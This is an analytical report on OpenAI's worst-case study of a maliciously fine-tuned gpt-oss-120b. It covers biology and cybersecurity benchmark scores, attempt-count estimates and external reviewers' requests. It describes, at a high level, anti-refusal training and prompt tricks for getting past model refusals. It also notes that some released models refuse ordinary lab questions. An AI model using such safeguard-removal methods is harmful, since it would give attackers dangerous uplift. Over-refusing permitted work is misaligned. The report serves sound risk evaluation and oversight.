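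The argument is plausible, and the cybersecurity run gives it some indirect support. There too, OpenAI tried to improve a model that already had extensive training in using tools over many steps, with little success.

The biology run included chemistry questions, but none of the tests that OpenAI reported for the fine-tuned model was specifically about chemical weapons. Under the framework, OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and it uses the results as indicators for the whole "biological and chemical" category.

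### The models chosen for comparison

OpenAI compared the fine-tuned model with o3, with three open-weight models from Chinese developers and, where it had the data, with human experts. The conditions in its own biology tests were not the same for every model:

| Model | How OpenAI dealt with refusals | Web access | Extra biology training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b | Anti-refusal training | Yes | Yes |
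| o3 | Anti-refusal version | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2, Qwen3 Thinking | Prompts designed to get around refusals | No | No |

The public cannot use the anti-refusal version of o3. Wallace and colleagues included it as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get from the hosted o3, either by tricking it into answering or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. In the cybersecurity tests, they used the ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time, and did not compare the results with other open-weight models.

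OpenAI at first used DeepSeek R1-0528 as the main open-weight comparison, then added Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they came out during the study. To estimate what an open model could do with a browser, Wallace and colleagues also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a hosted search product that appears to run on a version of DeepSeek R1.

OpenAI did not fine-tune the competing models, because it lacked the capacity to repeat the procedure for each one. This makes gpt-oss look stronger relative to them than it would if all the models were treated equally. If an open model matches the fine-tuned gpt-oss without the extra training and the browser, that is good evidence that gpt-oss adds little. If gpt-oss scores higher, the lead could be due to the model itself or to the extra training and the browser. For a more even comparison, the researchers also tested the released gpt-oss without web access.

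### Two sets of numbers

The scores in the paper and the model card don't match exactly. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned a near-final checkpoint, a copy of the model saved shortly before training ended, while the card reports on the release version, which people can download. They describe the two versions as similar in capability.

Some of the differences change a stated finding. In the paper, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beats o3 by one point on the tacit knowledge test, whereas in the card OpenAI wrote that o3 was still the best model on it. A one-point lead is too small to mean much. The accounts also differ on simulated break-ins to computer networks. In the paper, every model scored 0% unless it received hints, but according to the card, no model could solve any of them even with hints.

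The two documents also use different tests of virology troubleshooting, so the checkpoint does not explain every mismatch. The card reports results on a set of 350 questions, on which the average human scored 40%. The paper reports results on 101 text-only questions from an updated test. Human experts averaged 22% on the full updated test, which includes images. Scores on the two tests are not comparable.

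### Publishing the method

A paper on making a model more dangerous could help an attacker. Wallace and colleagues decided that the benefits of openness outweighed this risk because they shared only high-level details. The general idea of removing refusals was already known. OpenAI did not release the fine-tuned weights. An attacker could have used them without the money and expertise assumed in the threat model.

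This secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the results by running the fine-tuned models. The reviewers had access to more information than the public, including a detailed description of the training data and records of the fine-tuned o4-mini's runs, but METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement.

ICLR later accepted the paper for its 2026 conference. In the original abstract, Wallace and colleagues wrote that their results had contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. In the ICLR abstract, they wrote instead that the results led them to believe the "net new harm" from the release "is limited".

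## How capable was the fine-tuned model in biology?

The fine-tuned model answered written questions about biological threats about as well as o3, but it was much worse than human specialists at working out why a laboratory procedure had failed. OpenAI measured this with four tests, and SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates risks from new biotechnology and also reviewed the study's methods, ran several more. Most of the improvement over the released model came from ending its refusals and letting it search the web, while the specialist biology training added little.

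### Scores on OpenAI's tests

OpenAI's tests consist of long written questions about biological threats, multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, and two sets of exercises in debugging laboratory procedures, ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench. Wallace and colleagues reported the scores below, in per cent. Each gpt-oss row adds one change to the row above it. o3 had anti-refusal training and web access, while the three open models at the bottom had neither.

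| Model | Long written questions | Tacit knowledge | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b as released | 0.0 | 68.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| + anti-refusal training | 62.5 | 67.0 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| + web browsing | 66.9 | 75.4 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| + extra biology training | 71.5 | 75.7 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| o3 | 72.0 | 76.9 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 74.4 | 68.7 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
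| Kimi K2 | 66.6 | 74.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 76.8 | 67.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| Human experts | about 20 | 63 (80th percentile), 80 (consensus) | 42 (median), 54 (see below) | 36.4 (80th percentile) |

An expert at the 80th percentile did better than about four-fifths of the experts who took the test.

The fully fine-tuned gpt-oss averaged 50.3% across the four tests, compared with 55.1% for o3 and between 43.7% and 46.3% for the three other open models. o3 beat gpt-oss by 11.0 and 6.5 points on the two debugging tests, and the two models scored about the same on the other two tests.

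### Long written questions

OpenAI wrote these questions with Gryphon Scientific, which had experience with dangerous pathogens from national security work. They cover OpenAI's five stages of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. The model writes a long answer, and another language model grades it against a detailed rubric. According to OpenAI's model card, the grader was a version of OpenAI's o1-preview without its safety measures. OpenAI compared the grader's scores with a biosecurity expert's and adjusted the rubric in response to the expert's comments.

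The released model scored zero because it refused every question. After anti-refusal training removed the refusals, it scored 62.5%. That training rewarded the model for complying and was not meant to teach it biology, so the model almost certainly already had the knowledge it needed for that score.

The competing open models also refused some of these questions. Wallace and colleagues used prompts meant to avoid refusals, and they also asked repeatedly and discarded any refusals.

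Human experts scored about 20%, less than a third of what any model scored once it answered. This is weak evidence that the models know more than experts do. Wallace and colleagues call the human figure approximate, and they don't say how many experts took part or how much time the experts had. Long, thorough answers also tend to score better on a rubric, and a language model can write one in a minute or two.

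The test also does little to distinguish between models. Wallace and colleagues found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored within noise of all three open competitors and half a point below o3. A much more dangerous model might not score much higher.

### Tacit knowledge and majority voting

The tacit knowledge test, also made with Gryphon Scientific, covers the same five stages in multiple-choice form. Answering some of the questions would require tracking down a paper's authors or knowing people in the field. Others concern problems that only people who have tried the procedure know how to solve.

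OpenAI compares the models with two scores from human experts, who all had a PhD in a relevant field, such as virology or microbiology, and at least a year of laboratory work. An individual expert at the 80th percentile got 63% right. The consensus score is higher, at 80%, because it uses the most common expert answer to each question. Every model scored above the individual expert but not above the consensus. The released gpt-oss, with no web access or extra training, scored five percentage points above the individual expert.

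The paper's text and the model card disagree about whether the fine-tuned gpt-oss or o3 did best on this test. The paper's chart doesn't settle the question because it shows nine values for eight models. If the values are read in the order of the legend, o3 scored 76.9% and the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 75.7%, which agrees with the card. But if o3 scored 75.5%, the ninth value, and gpt-oss scored 76.9%, then gpt-oss would lead by about a point, as the text says.

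Wallace and colleagues tested whether voting would raise the model's score. They had it answer each question several times independently and took the most common answer, a method they call consensus@k, where k is the number of attempts. The score did not improve as k increased, and they concluded that voting was not an effective way to elicit the model's full capability.

Voting corrects only random mistakes. If a model had a 75% chance of getting each question right on any attempt, the majority of 11 attempts would be right about 97% of the time. If it instead always got the same three-quarters of the questions right and gave the same wrong answers to the rest, its score would stay at 75% however often it tried. The flat result suggests that gpt-oss was closer to the second case, and that it missed questions because it lacked the knowledge or had learned something false. An attacker who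 asked it the same question many times would mostly get the same mistakes.

Wallace and colleagues reported voting results only for the tacit knowledge test. Voting requires answers that match exactly, so it would be hard to apply to the long written questions or the debugging exercises.

### Debugging laboratory procedures

FutureHouse, an organisation that develops AI for biology research, created ProtocolQA as a multiple-choice test. OpenAI removed the answer options from 108 of the questions, which makes the test harder and more realistic. Each question describes a faulty procedure and the failed result and asks for a short written fix, which GPT-4o grades.

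For comparison, OpenAI gave the test to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. Their median score was 42%. OpenAI also uses a figure of 54%, which Wallace and colleagues describe as the 80th percentile and the model card describes as the experts' consensus. The 80th percentile seems more likely, because it is hard to take a vote among short written answers. Either way, both models scored below the median scientist, with the fine-tuned gpt-oss at 28.2% and o3 at 39.2%.

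OpenAI checked that gpt-oss never refused a ProtocolQA question, so its low score reflects a lack of ability. OpenAI made training exercises in troubleshooting lab protocols by having o3 insert errors into procedures from the internet. The fully fine-tuned model still scored only 1.7 points higher than the released one, a difference of about two questions.

The procedures in ProtocolQA are public, so a model may have learned the correct versions during training. OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench during the study to avoid this. It asked scientists to write down procedures they had personally used in the laboratory and that were not available online. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change several of its steps significantly. They then wrote three questions about each procedure, introducing a realistic mistake, such as a poor technique for breaking up tissue, and describing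 the failed result. OpenAI kept 52 of the more than 100 procedures after other experts had checked them.

The models answered 52 questions, one for each procedure. Twelve other experts with PhDs answered the same questions, and OpenAI used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as its warning level. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 25.7%.

Each of TroubleshootingBench's 52 questions is worth 1.9 points, so the model was five or six questions short of the warning level. Its score of 25.7% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, including the variation from which questions happen to be on the test. The warning level is just inside that margin, so TroubleshootingBench alone isn't enough to conclude with confidence that the model is below it. ProtocolQA gives firmer evidence because its margin is about 8.5 points and the model scored almost 14 points below the median scientist.

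Wallace and colleagues also report that both the released and the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored higher than the three open competitors on TroubleshootingBench, and that the differences were statistically significant. The leads range from 4.6 to 9.0 points, or about two to five of the 52 questions. Differences of that size can be significant if the researchers ran each question many times or compared the models question by question. Repeated runs would establish that gpt-oss is better on these questions, but they would be weaker evidence of how it would compare on a different set.

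### Where the improvement came from

The change in score from each row of the table to the next gives a rough estimate of what each step contributed, in percentage points:

| Step | Long written questions | Tacit knowledge | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-refusal training | +62.5 | −1.0 | −4.0 | +0.7 |
| Web browsing | +4.4 | +8.4 | +3.1 | +0.9 |
| Extra biology training | +4.6 | +0.3 | +2.6 | +1.1 |
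| Total | +71.5 | +7.7 | +1.7 | +2.7 |

Anti-refusal training accounts for 87% of the improvement on the long written questions. It did not raise scores on tacit knowledge or ProtocolQA, which fell slightly. The four-point drop on ProtocolQA amounts to about four questions and could be due to chance or a small side effect of the training.

Browsing added 4.2 points on average. It helped most on the tacit knowledge questions, which is odd because Gryphon and OpenAI meant them to be hard to look up. Some answers may be easier to find than the question writers thought, or background reading may help the model rule out wrong options. The gain was also about twice what OpenAI's deep research got from web access on a similar test, which fits with gpt-oss's weak recall of facts.

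The extra biology training added 2.2 points on average, mostly on the long written questions and ProtocolQA. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology model's improvement to anti-refusal training and the browser.

Readers need the paper's figures to separate the effects of these steps. OpenAI wrote in the model card that every version of gpt-oss, including those without malicious fine-tuning, had web access on the long written questions. Comparing those versions would therefore not isolate the effect of browsing.

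An attacker would thus get most of the measured improvement from the two cheapest steps, removing the refusals and connecting a browser. The step that needed specialist data and OpenAI's training system added the least. This is reassuring about what a rich attacker could add, provided OpenAI's training was good enough to bring out what the model could learn, but an attacker with a small budget could still get within about two points of OpenAI's worst case on these tests.

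### SecureBio's tests

Together with OpenAI, SecureBio ran four further tests:

- The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers the knowledge needed to work with a set of pathogens that experts selected.
- The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test has 200 questions on basic laboratory methods.
- The Virology Capabilities Test is about troubleshooting experiments with viruses.
- World-Class Biology has 70 open questions on subjects that only a small number of experts know well, and a grader marks the answers against a rubric.

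The first three allow more than one correct option per question, which makes guessing much harder than on an ordinary multiple-choice test.

On average the worst-case versions of gpt-oss performed similarly to o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing, for which Perplexity Deep Research served as the stand-in. Wallace and colleagues reported these scores, in per cent, on three of the tests:

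| Model | Human pathogens | Molecular biology | World-class biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b + anti-refusal training | 48.7 | 47.9 | 42.0 |
| + web browsing | 54.2 | 48.5 | 49.6 |
| + extra biology training | 53.6 | 48.8 | 47.9 |
| o3 | 49.0 | 47.5 | 54.8 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528, no browsing | 44.1 | 43.0 | 26.7 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 50.6 | 44.3 | 43.1 |

The fine-tuned gpt-oss and o3 had almost the same average on these three tests, 50.1% and 50.4%. gpt-oss was 4.6 points ahead on human pathogens, while o3 was 6.9 points ahead on world-class biology, where rare knowledge matters most. Browsing again raised scores, by 4.6 points on average.

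The extra biology training did not clearly improve the model's scores, which changed by −0.6, +0.3 and −1.7 points, all small enough to be noise. The modest gains on OpenAI's own tests may therefore partly reflect similarities between the training data and those tests. For example, OpenAI had trained the model on exercises much like ProtocolQA and on material about tacit knowledge from Gryphon Scientific, which also helped write two of the tests. Chance could also explain the difference in results. If the similarities were the cause, OpenAI's scores slightly overstate how much the training improved the model's general ability in biology.

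The virology test may be the most relevant to real danger. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, considers it substantially more informative about biological risk than LAB-Bench, the collection that includes ProtocolQA, partly because it tests practical knowledge relevant to making pathogens. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, developed the test with 57 expert virologists. It has 322 questions, and the models took the 101 that need no images.

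Most of the models' scores were between 36% and 45%. The experts averaged 22% on the full test, but this is only a rough comparison. On the older set of virology questions in the model card, every model also scored above the human average, and o3 scored highest. The models thus beat the average expert in virology, although they trail experts on general laboratory procedures in OpenAI's debugging tests. The difference in question format may explain some of this, since a model choosing from a list of options can select a right answer that it would not have generated itself.

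Besides the fixed questions, SecureBio gave the model long biological design problems and agent tasks, in which a model works through a problem over many steps. Its staff also probed the model by hand, which is known as red-teaming. According to OpenAI's summary in the card, the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better across these evaluations than DeepSeek R1-0528 without fine-tuning, but remained below o3 in "overall reliability and depth". OpenAI published no scores for the agent tasks or the red-teaming. The finding is compatible with the similar averages on the question sets, because a model can match another on single questions and make more mistakes over a long task.

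SecureBio has kept using these tests on later models, and refusals have become a larger problem. It ran all four on an unreleased model, which did better on the virology test than any other model SecureBio had tested. On the pathogen and molecular biology tests, Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT 5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions but outscored the unreleased model on those they answered. Even questions about ordinary laboratory work can now trigger refusals, so a test of a released model may greatly understate its knowledge. For its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio ran three of the tests on both a "helpful-only" version and the version meant for release, much as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss.

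### OpenAI's verdict

OpenAI found that biology was gpt-oss-120b's strongest area. It wrote in the model card that the fine-tuned model showed "notable strength" in answering text questions about biology and harmful scenarios, but did not reach the warning scores on complex debugging tasks. It added that a text-only model is less useful in laboratory work that depends on seeing things. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the model had not reached High capability in biology and chemistry.

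The scores support the description of the model's strengths and weaknesses. They support the conclusion about High capability less directly, because the model scored above the human baseline on the long written questions and above the individual expert on tacit knowledge. Of OpenAI's human comparisons, only the experts' consensus on tacit knowledge and the two debugging tests still counted clearly against High capability.

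o3 was in a similar position, as it had passed the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, with ProtocolQA the exception, according to METR. TroubleshootingBench gave OpenAI a second measure of the same weakness, and there o3 was only about two questions short of the warning level.

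## How capable was the fine-tuned model in cybersecurity?

Malicious fine-tuning barely improved gpt-oss at hacking. The fine-tuned model did slightly better than the released one on professional-level puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error, and it still scored just below o3. Without help, it did not complete an attack on any of OpenAI's five simulated networks. It failed mostly because it managed long tasks badly, which extra training on security puzzles did little to fix. These results date from mid-2025, and OpenAI's hosted models have since completed attacks on most of the same networks.

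### Puzzles and simulated networks

OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges may require the player to exploit a flawed website, take a program apart to find its weakness, find an input that makes a running program misbehave, or defeat encryption. A cybersecurity expert at OpenAI sorted the challenges into high-school, collegiate and professional levels. Solving a collegiate or professional challenge takes at least two chained exploitation steps, and the solution can't be copied from a textbook.

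In 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4o on an earlier set of challenges, with ten attempts at each. The model solved 19% of the high-school challenges, none of the collegiate ones and 1% of the professional ones. By the time of gpt-oss, OpenAI had stopped reporting high-school results in its model cards because those challenges had become too easy to indicate risk.

For the cybersecurity run, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on the high-school, collegiate and uncategorised sets, 264 challenges in total. They used Cybench, a public set of similar challenges, to decide when to stop training, because a model trained too long on a small set can start to memorise it.

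A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the model has to carry out a whole attack. The model receives a goal and a login key, and must plan a route, find weaknesses and combine them. In the hardest of OpenAI's five ranges, the target is an online shop spread over several machines. One of the easier ranges mainly involves gaining extra privileges in a small network.

Ranges are more realistic than puzzles but easier than real targets. OpenAI noted in its later system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, that its ranges had no defenders to notice an intruder and little of the clutter of a working network.

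Wallace and colleagues had no human scores for comparison, but they expected that a security professional could solve all five ranges and most of the puzzles. They thought a good result would not prove High capability, but a poor one would strongly suggest that the model lacked skills it needed to carry out attacks on its own.

### What a pass@12 score means

OpenAI had the model attempt each puzzle 16 times and reported a figure called pass@12, the estimated chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. If a model succeeds c times in n attempts, the standard estimate for k attempts is

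pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible selections that contain no success.

Suppose the model solves a puzzle once in 16 attempts. There are C(16, 12) = 1,820 ways to pick 12 of the attempts, and C(15, 12) = 455 of them miss the successful one. The estimate is therefore 1 − 455/1,820, or 75%. It rises quickly with further successes:

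| Successes in 16 attempts | Chance that one attempt succeeds (pass@1) | Chance that at least one of 12 succeeds (pass@12) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 6.3% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 95.0% |
| 3 | 18.8% | 99.3% |
| 5 or more | 31.3% or more | 100% |

The reported score is the average over the puzzles. A model that solved every puzzle exactly once in 16 attempts would score 75%, even though about 94% of its attempts failed. A pass@12 score is therefore close to the share of puzzles the model can solve at all, and is a poor measure of how reliably it solves them. The metric suits a worst-case study of an attacker who can keep trying, but it overstates the danger from one who gets only one attempt.

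### Scores on the professional puzzles

The fine-tuned model's small gain on the professional puzzles was within the confidence intervals of the original model's score. In the model card, OpenAI reported that the fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3. OpenAI left out the fine-tuned model's collegiate score because it had been trained on those puzzles. On the collegiate set, o3 came first and the version of gpt-oss-120b intended for release came second.

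A three-point gap is too small to rank the two models. In a set of 50 puzzles, for example, one lucky success on a puzzle the model otherwise never solves would add 1.5 points, so two such successes would close the gap.

The paper's error bars are also rough. Wallace and colleagues produced them by repeatedly drawing a random sample from each puzzle's attempts, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the score. They call the result a 95% interval, but they cut off 5% at each end, which makes it a 90% interval. The method accounts for random variation between attempts but not for the choice of puzzles.

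They add that the intervals can be skewed. If the model solved a puzzle once in 16 attempts, about 36% of the new samples contain no success on it, while a puzzle it never solved has no successes in any sample. The intervals therefore tend to extend further below the estimate than above it.

### Zero on the ranges

No version of gpt-oss solved any of the five ranges unaided in 30 attempts each, and neither did o3. These results don't rule out a low success rate, since a model with a 9.5% chance of success on each attempt would still fail 30 times in a row about 5% of the time.

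ChatGPT agent failed all 16 of its attempts at the privilege range when OpenAI first tested it in July 2025. The following month, OpenAI reported in the GPT-5 system card that ChatGPT agent had solved the same range once in 30 attempts, and that the smaller model gpt-5-thinking-mini had solved it twice. OpenAI's hosted models could therefore already solve one of the ranges occasionally when gpt-oss came out.

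OpenAI also tested the models with hints that gave a rough plan for reaching the goal. Wallace and colleagues implied that the hints helped, but the model card reports no success even with them. The web version of the card still reports this.

The GPT-5 results make the paper's account more plausible. With hints, gpt-5-thinking occasionally solved two of the easier ranges, and gpt-5-thinking-mini solved four of the five, including the online shop. OpenAI called the gpt-5-thinking result a slight improvement over o3. Hints could clearly help models of that generation, but this doesn't establish that they helped gpt-oss. If they did, an attacker who could already plan a break-in might have got more help from the model than its unaided score implies.

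### Why the training added so little

Removing refusals and connecting a browser had brought most of the improvement in biology, but they helped little in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss already attempted every cybersecurity task, so there were no refusals for anti-refusal training to remove.

The browser also helped little. Wallace and colleagues used another model to classify the attempts and found that the fine-tuned model did not try to browse 74% of the time, and that browsing turned up information that helped it make progress only 4% of the time. If both figures are shares of all attempts, the browser helped in about one in seven of the attempts in which the model used it. Because OpenAI had blocked published solutions, the test is a fair guide to attacks on new targets, which have no solutions online, but a weaker guide to attacks that follow a published description of a known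 flaw.

Most failures had little to do with security knowledge. The model misunderstood the time limits on its tools, waited on slow commands, or gave up early and guessed the flag. It also made mistakes using its tools, ignored useful hints on the ranges, and dropped promising approaches too soon, whereas GPT-4o, a year earlier, had often stuck to a strategy that wasn't working.

Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that security training did little to fix such habits, since the model's original training had already targeted them. Their explanation fits the pattern of failures, but the training set may also have contributed. It was small and, although it covered cryptography well, contained no real-world "zero-days", which are flaws unknown to the software's makers.

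Later results from OpenAI support the view that general working habits were holding the models back, and that better general skills could raise hacking scores considerably even though more puzzles had not. gpt-5-thinking-mini did better on the ranges than the larger gpt-5-thinking, and OpenAI thought this was likely because the smaller model typically worked for longer. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, improved sharply on the puzzles. OpenAI attributed part of this to "compaction", which lets the model continue a task beyond the amount of text it can handle at once without losing track.

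### Other ways to raise the score

The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning. They had an internal predecessor of o3 solve the high-school and uncategorised puzzles, kept the successful attempts, and trained gpt-oss to imitate them. In a second version, gpt-oss first reworded each message in its own style to bring the examples closer to what it would normally write. Neither version improved the score.

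OpenAI then had the model propose several commands at each point in a puzzle and pick the one it thought best. This helped only a little, perhaps because a model that tends to abandon good approaches will also misjudge which command is most promising.

Wallace and colleagues say that none of these methods added more than four percentage points or would have brought gpt-oss level with o3. The second claim seems inconsistent with the model card, where the gap to o3 was only three points. The gains may have been measured from a lower starting point, or on the slightly different version of the model used in the paper. Either way, a few points would not have changed the overall conclusion.

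### How many attempts an attacker would need

The remaining option is to keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated how many attempts gpt-oss would need to reach 75% on the professional puzzles by fitting this formula to its scores:

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)).

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α reflects how similar the attempts are. The attempts are independent when α is 1, but at lower values the model tends to repeat its mistakes, so each new attempt adds less to the overall chance of success. The calculation gave 367 attempts.

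α greatly affects how many attempts a model needs. For example, a hypothetical model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would have a 75% chance of succeeding at least once after 14 attempts if they were independent. With α at 0.436, it would need about 370 attempts.

The researchers call this estimate naive. The formula assumes that the model would eventually solve every puzzle, so 367 attempts is too low if some are beyond it. The paper is also inconsistent about the target. A chart caption gives 50% as the level of a human professional and estimates that reaching it would take hundreds of attempts. Under the formula, reaching 50% would take at most about 184 attempts, half the number needed to reach 75%.

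A well-resourced group working in private may be able to make hundreds of attempts, for example when searching open-source software for flaws. It can run the software on its own machines, test each suspected flaw and discard the failures. With an open-weight model, it also faces no usage limits.

Failed attempts are a serious problem for someone trying to break into a live system unnoticed, because each one may leave traces or set off an alarm, and a careless command may shut the intruder out. Wallace and colleagues therefore thought the number of attempts needed would probably deter such attackers. The distinction between breaking into live systems and finding flaws in private matters for the release decision because finding flaws in private is itself one route to High capability.

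### OpenAI's verdict and later models

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was below this level. Its score of zero on the cyber ranges is good evidence that it could not carry out whole attacks by itself. The evidence on finding flaws is less direct, because the flaws in the puzzles were planted for solvers to find.

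The results say much less about the present state of the field. OpenAI's next models made rapid progress on four of the five ranges, while the company dropped the fifth, which involved tampering with shared files. The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card gives these results, based on 16 attempts per range:

| Range | gpt-5 | gpt-5-codex | gpt-5.1 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining privileges in a small network | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
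| Controlling an isolated machine | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Entering a cloud network through a web server | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Online shop | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Puzzle scores rose just as fast, from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). OpenAI still rated the newer model below High, partly because it was not consistent enough.

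That changed within months. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) describes the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cybersecurity capability. In the spring, the UK AI Security Institute tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the first model to complete it, succeeded in three of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

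The security company Irregular has tested several generations of OpenAI's models on simulated network attacks. In August 2025, when Irregular was called Pattern Labs, it reported that gpt-5-thinking succeeded 49% of the time on average. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average of 100% for that newer model, although the challenges may have changed since the earlier test. Irregular concluded that offensive use of GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

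## What did the outside reviewers ask for, and what did OpenAI change?

OpenAI finalised several of the tests after outsiders criticised an early version of the study. It had asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist who studies how AI agents exploit software flaws, to comment on its fine-tuning method. OpenAI met most of the requests the reviewers marked urgent. But METR also asked for the criteria OpenAI would use to rate a model High in biology. OpenAI had not disclosed them when METR published its account of the review in October 2025, two months after the release.

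### What the reviewers saw

The reviewers received a draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data and test software, and results from a practice run in which OpenAI maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini instead of gpt-oss. They could then question the researchers for an hour. OpenAI later told METR which recommendations it had adopted, and METR checked the changes against the published paper. SecureBio saw more of the final result because it also tested the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

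According to METR, OpenAI limited the reviewers to proposals that would improve elicitation or add a test, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and were feasible within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. An earlier version of the guidelines had also allowed proposals for safeguards. The time limit ruled out slower evidence, such as a laboratory trial comparing novices with and without the model, which would be directly relevant to OpenAI's definition of High.

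METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI wrote in the model card that it had engaged the experts to "independently review and validate" its method. "Review" fits METR's account better than "validate", because METR suggested improvements to the method and did not repeat the experiments.

### How many recommendations OpenAI adopted

OpenAI counted 22 recommendations from the three reviewers and said it had acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked urgent. METR says it made 17 recommendations, 6 of them urgent. Subtracting METR's figures from OpenAI's gives an impossible result, with five recommendations from SecureBio and Kang, six of them urgent. Both counts can be right only if some of the reviewers' requests overlapped or OpenAI divided them up differently. OpenAI's list of the changes it made has ten entries, one fewer than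 the 11 recommendations it said it had acted on.

METR's own tally of its requests is as follows:

| Type of request | Urgent requests met | All requests met |
|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Safeguards | None made | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 8 of 17 |

METR also writes that, according to the model card, OpenAI adopted 9 of METR's 17 requests. The card contains no such figure, because OpenAI did not break down its totals by reviewer. METR may have had the "9 of 12" urgent items in mind, or OpenAI may have counted the request for High criteria as met, whereas METR considers it only partly met. On either count, OpenAI adopted about half of METR's requests.

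OpenAI was more willing to push the model harder on existing tests than to add new ones. It turned down four of the six additional tests METR proposed. METR had not marked any of the four as urgent, but neither organisation has described them, so outsiders can't judge what they would have added. OpenAI told METR why it had declined these and other requests, but in the model card it published its reasons only for the urgent ones, so eight of the 11 refusals have no public explanation.

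### What OpenAI changed

METR made several requests about ProtocolQA, a test in which models must fix a faulty laboratory procedure, including extra checks of its reliability. An earlier version turned out to overestimate the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected the test and retested every model. METR does not report how large the error was. The correction made the scores more accurate, but it also moved the models further below the human experts, which made the release easier to justify. The old scores would therefore have been worth publishing alongside the new ones.

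METR also asked OpenAI to fine-tune the model on data more like ProtocolQA, so OpenAI added the exercises in which o3 had inserted errors into procedures. In the model card, OpenAI describes this as a test "to confirm no harmful uplift", which is an odd aim for a study meant to make the model as dangerous as possible. METR had classed the request as elicitation, an attempt to raise the score.

The most laborious change was adding TroubleshootingBench, the debugging test that OpenAI based on unpublished procedures. Prior exposure to test material tends to raise scores, so it could not explain gpt-oss's poor result on ProtocolQA. The new test was therefore more useful as a second measurement of the same skill than as a check for prior exposure.

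OpenAI also replaced an out-of-date virology test. OpenAI says in its list of changes that it ran the final version both in full and text-only. However, the paper gives scores only for the text-only questions, and the model card's results section still uses the older test.

Some requests were about reporting. METR wanted refusal rates from before and after the fine-tuning, with failures due to refusal separated from failures due to lack of ability. OpenAI added separate results for the anti-refusal model, and METR accepted these as sufficient. These results show that most of the gain on the long written questions came from fewer refusals. Wallace and colleagues report the refusal rates only vaguely, without a figure for each test.

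METR also asked for charts showing how scores change when the model gets more computing time or more attempts. It credits OpenAI with one such chart, for the tacit knowledge test in biology. The paper has others for cybersecurity, including the one used for the estimate of 367 attempts. It has none for the two debugging tests, where extra attempts would have been most informative because the model still scored below the experts.

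Outside reviewers also asked OpenAI to specify the money, skill and data it assumed "low-resource actors" would have. METR counts this request as met because the paper now describes the assumed attacker, but that attacker can spend a seven-figure sum on computing. The paper doesn't specify what someone with a few thousand dollars could do, and OpenAI left cost estimates for later work. This omission matters because the cheapest steps, removing refusals and connecting a browser, brought most of the improvement in biology.

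OpenAI also made some smaller changes. Its researchers checked their training settings with colleagues to get the best performance, tried having the model choose among several possible next steps in the cybersecurity puzzles, and described the human experts in more detail.

### The urgent requests OpenAI declined

OpenAI explained why it refused three urgent requests but didn't name the reviewers who made them. The requests probably came from SecureBio or Kang, since METR reports that OpenAI at least partly addressed all six that METR made.

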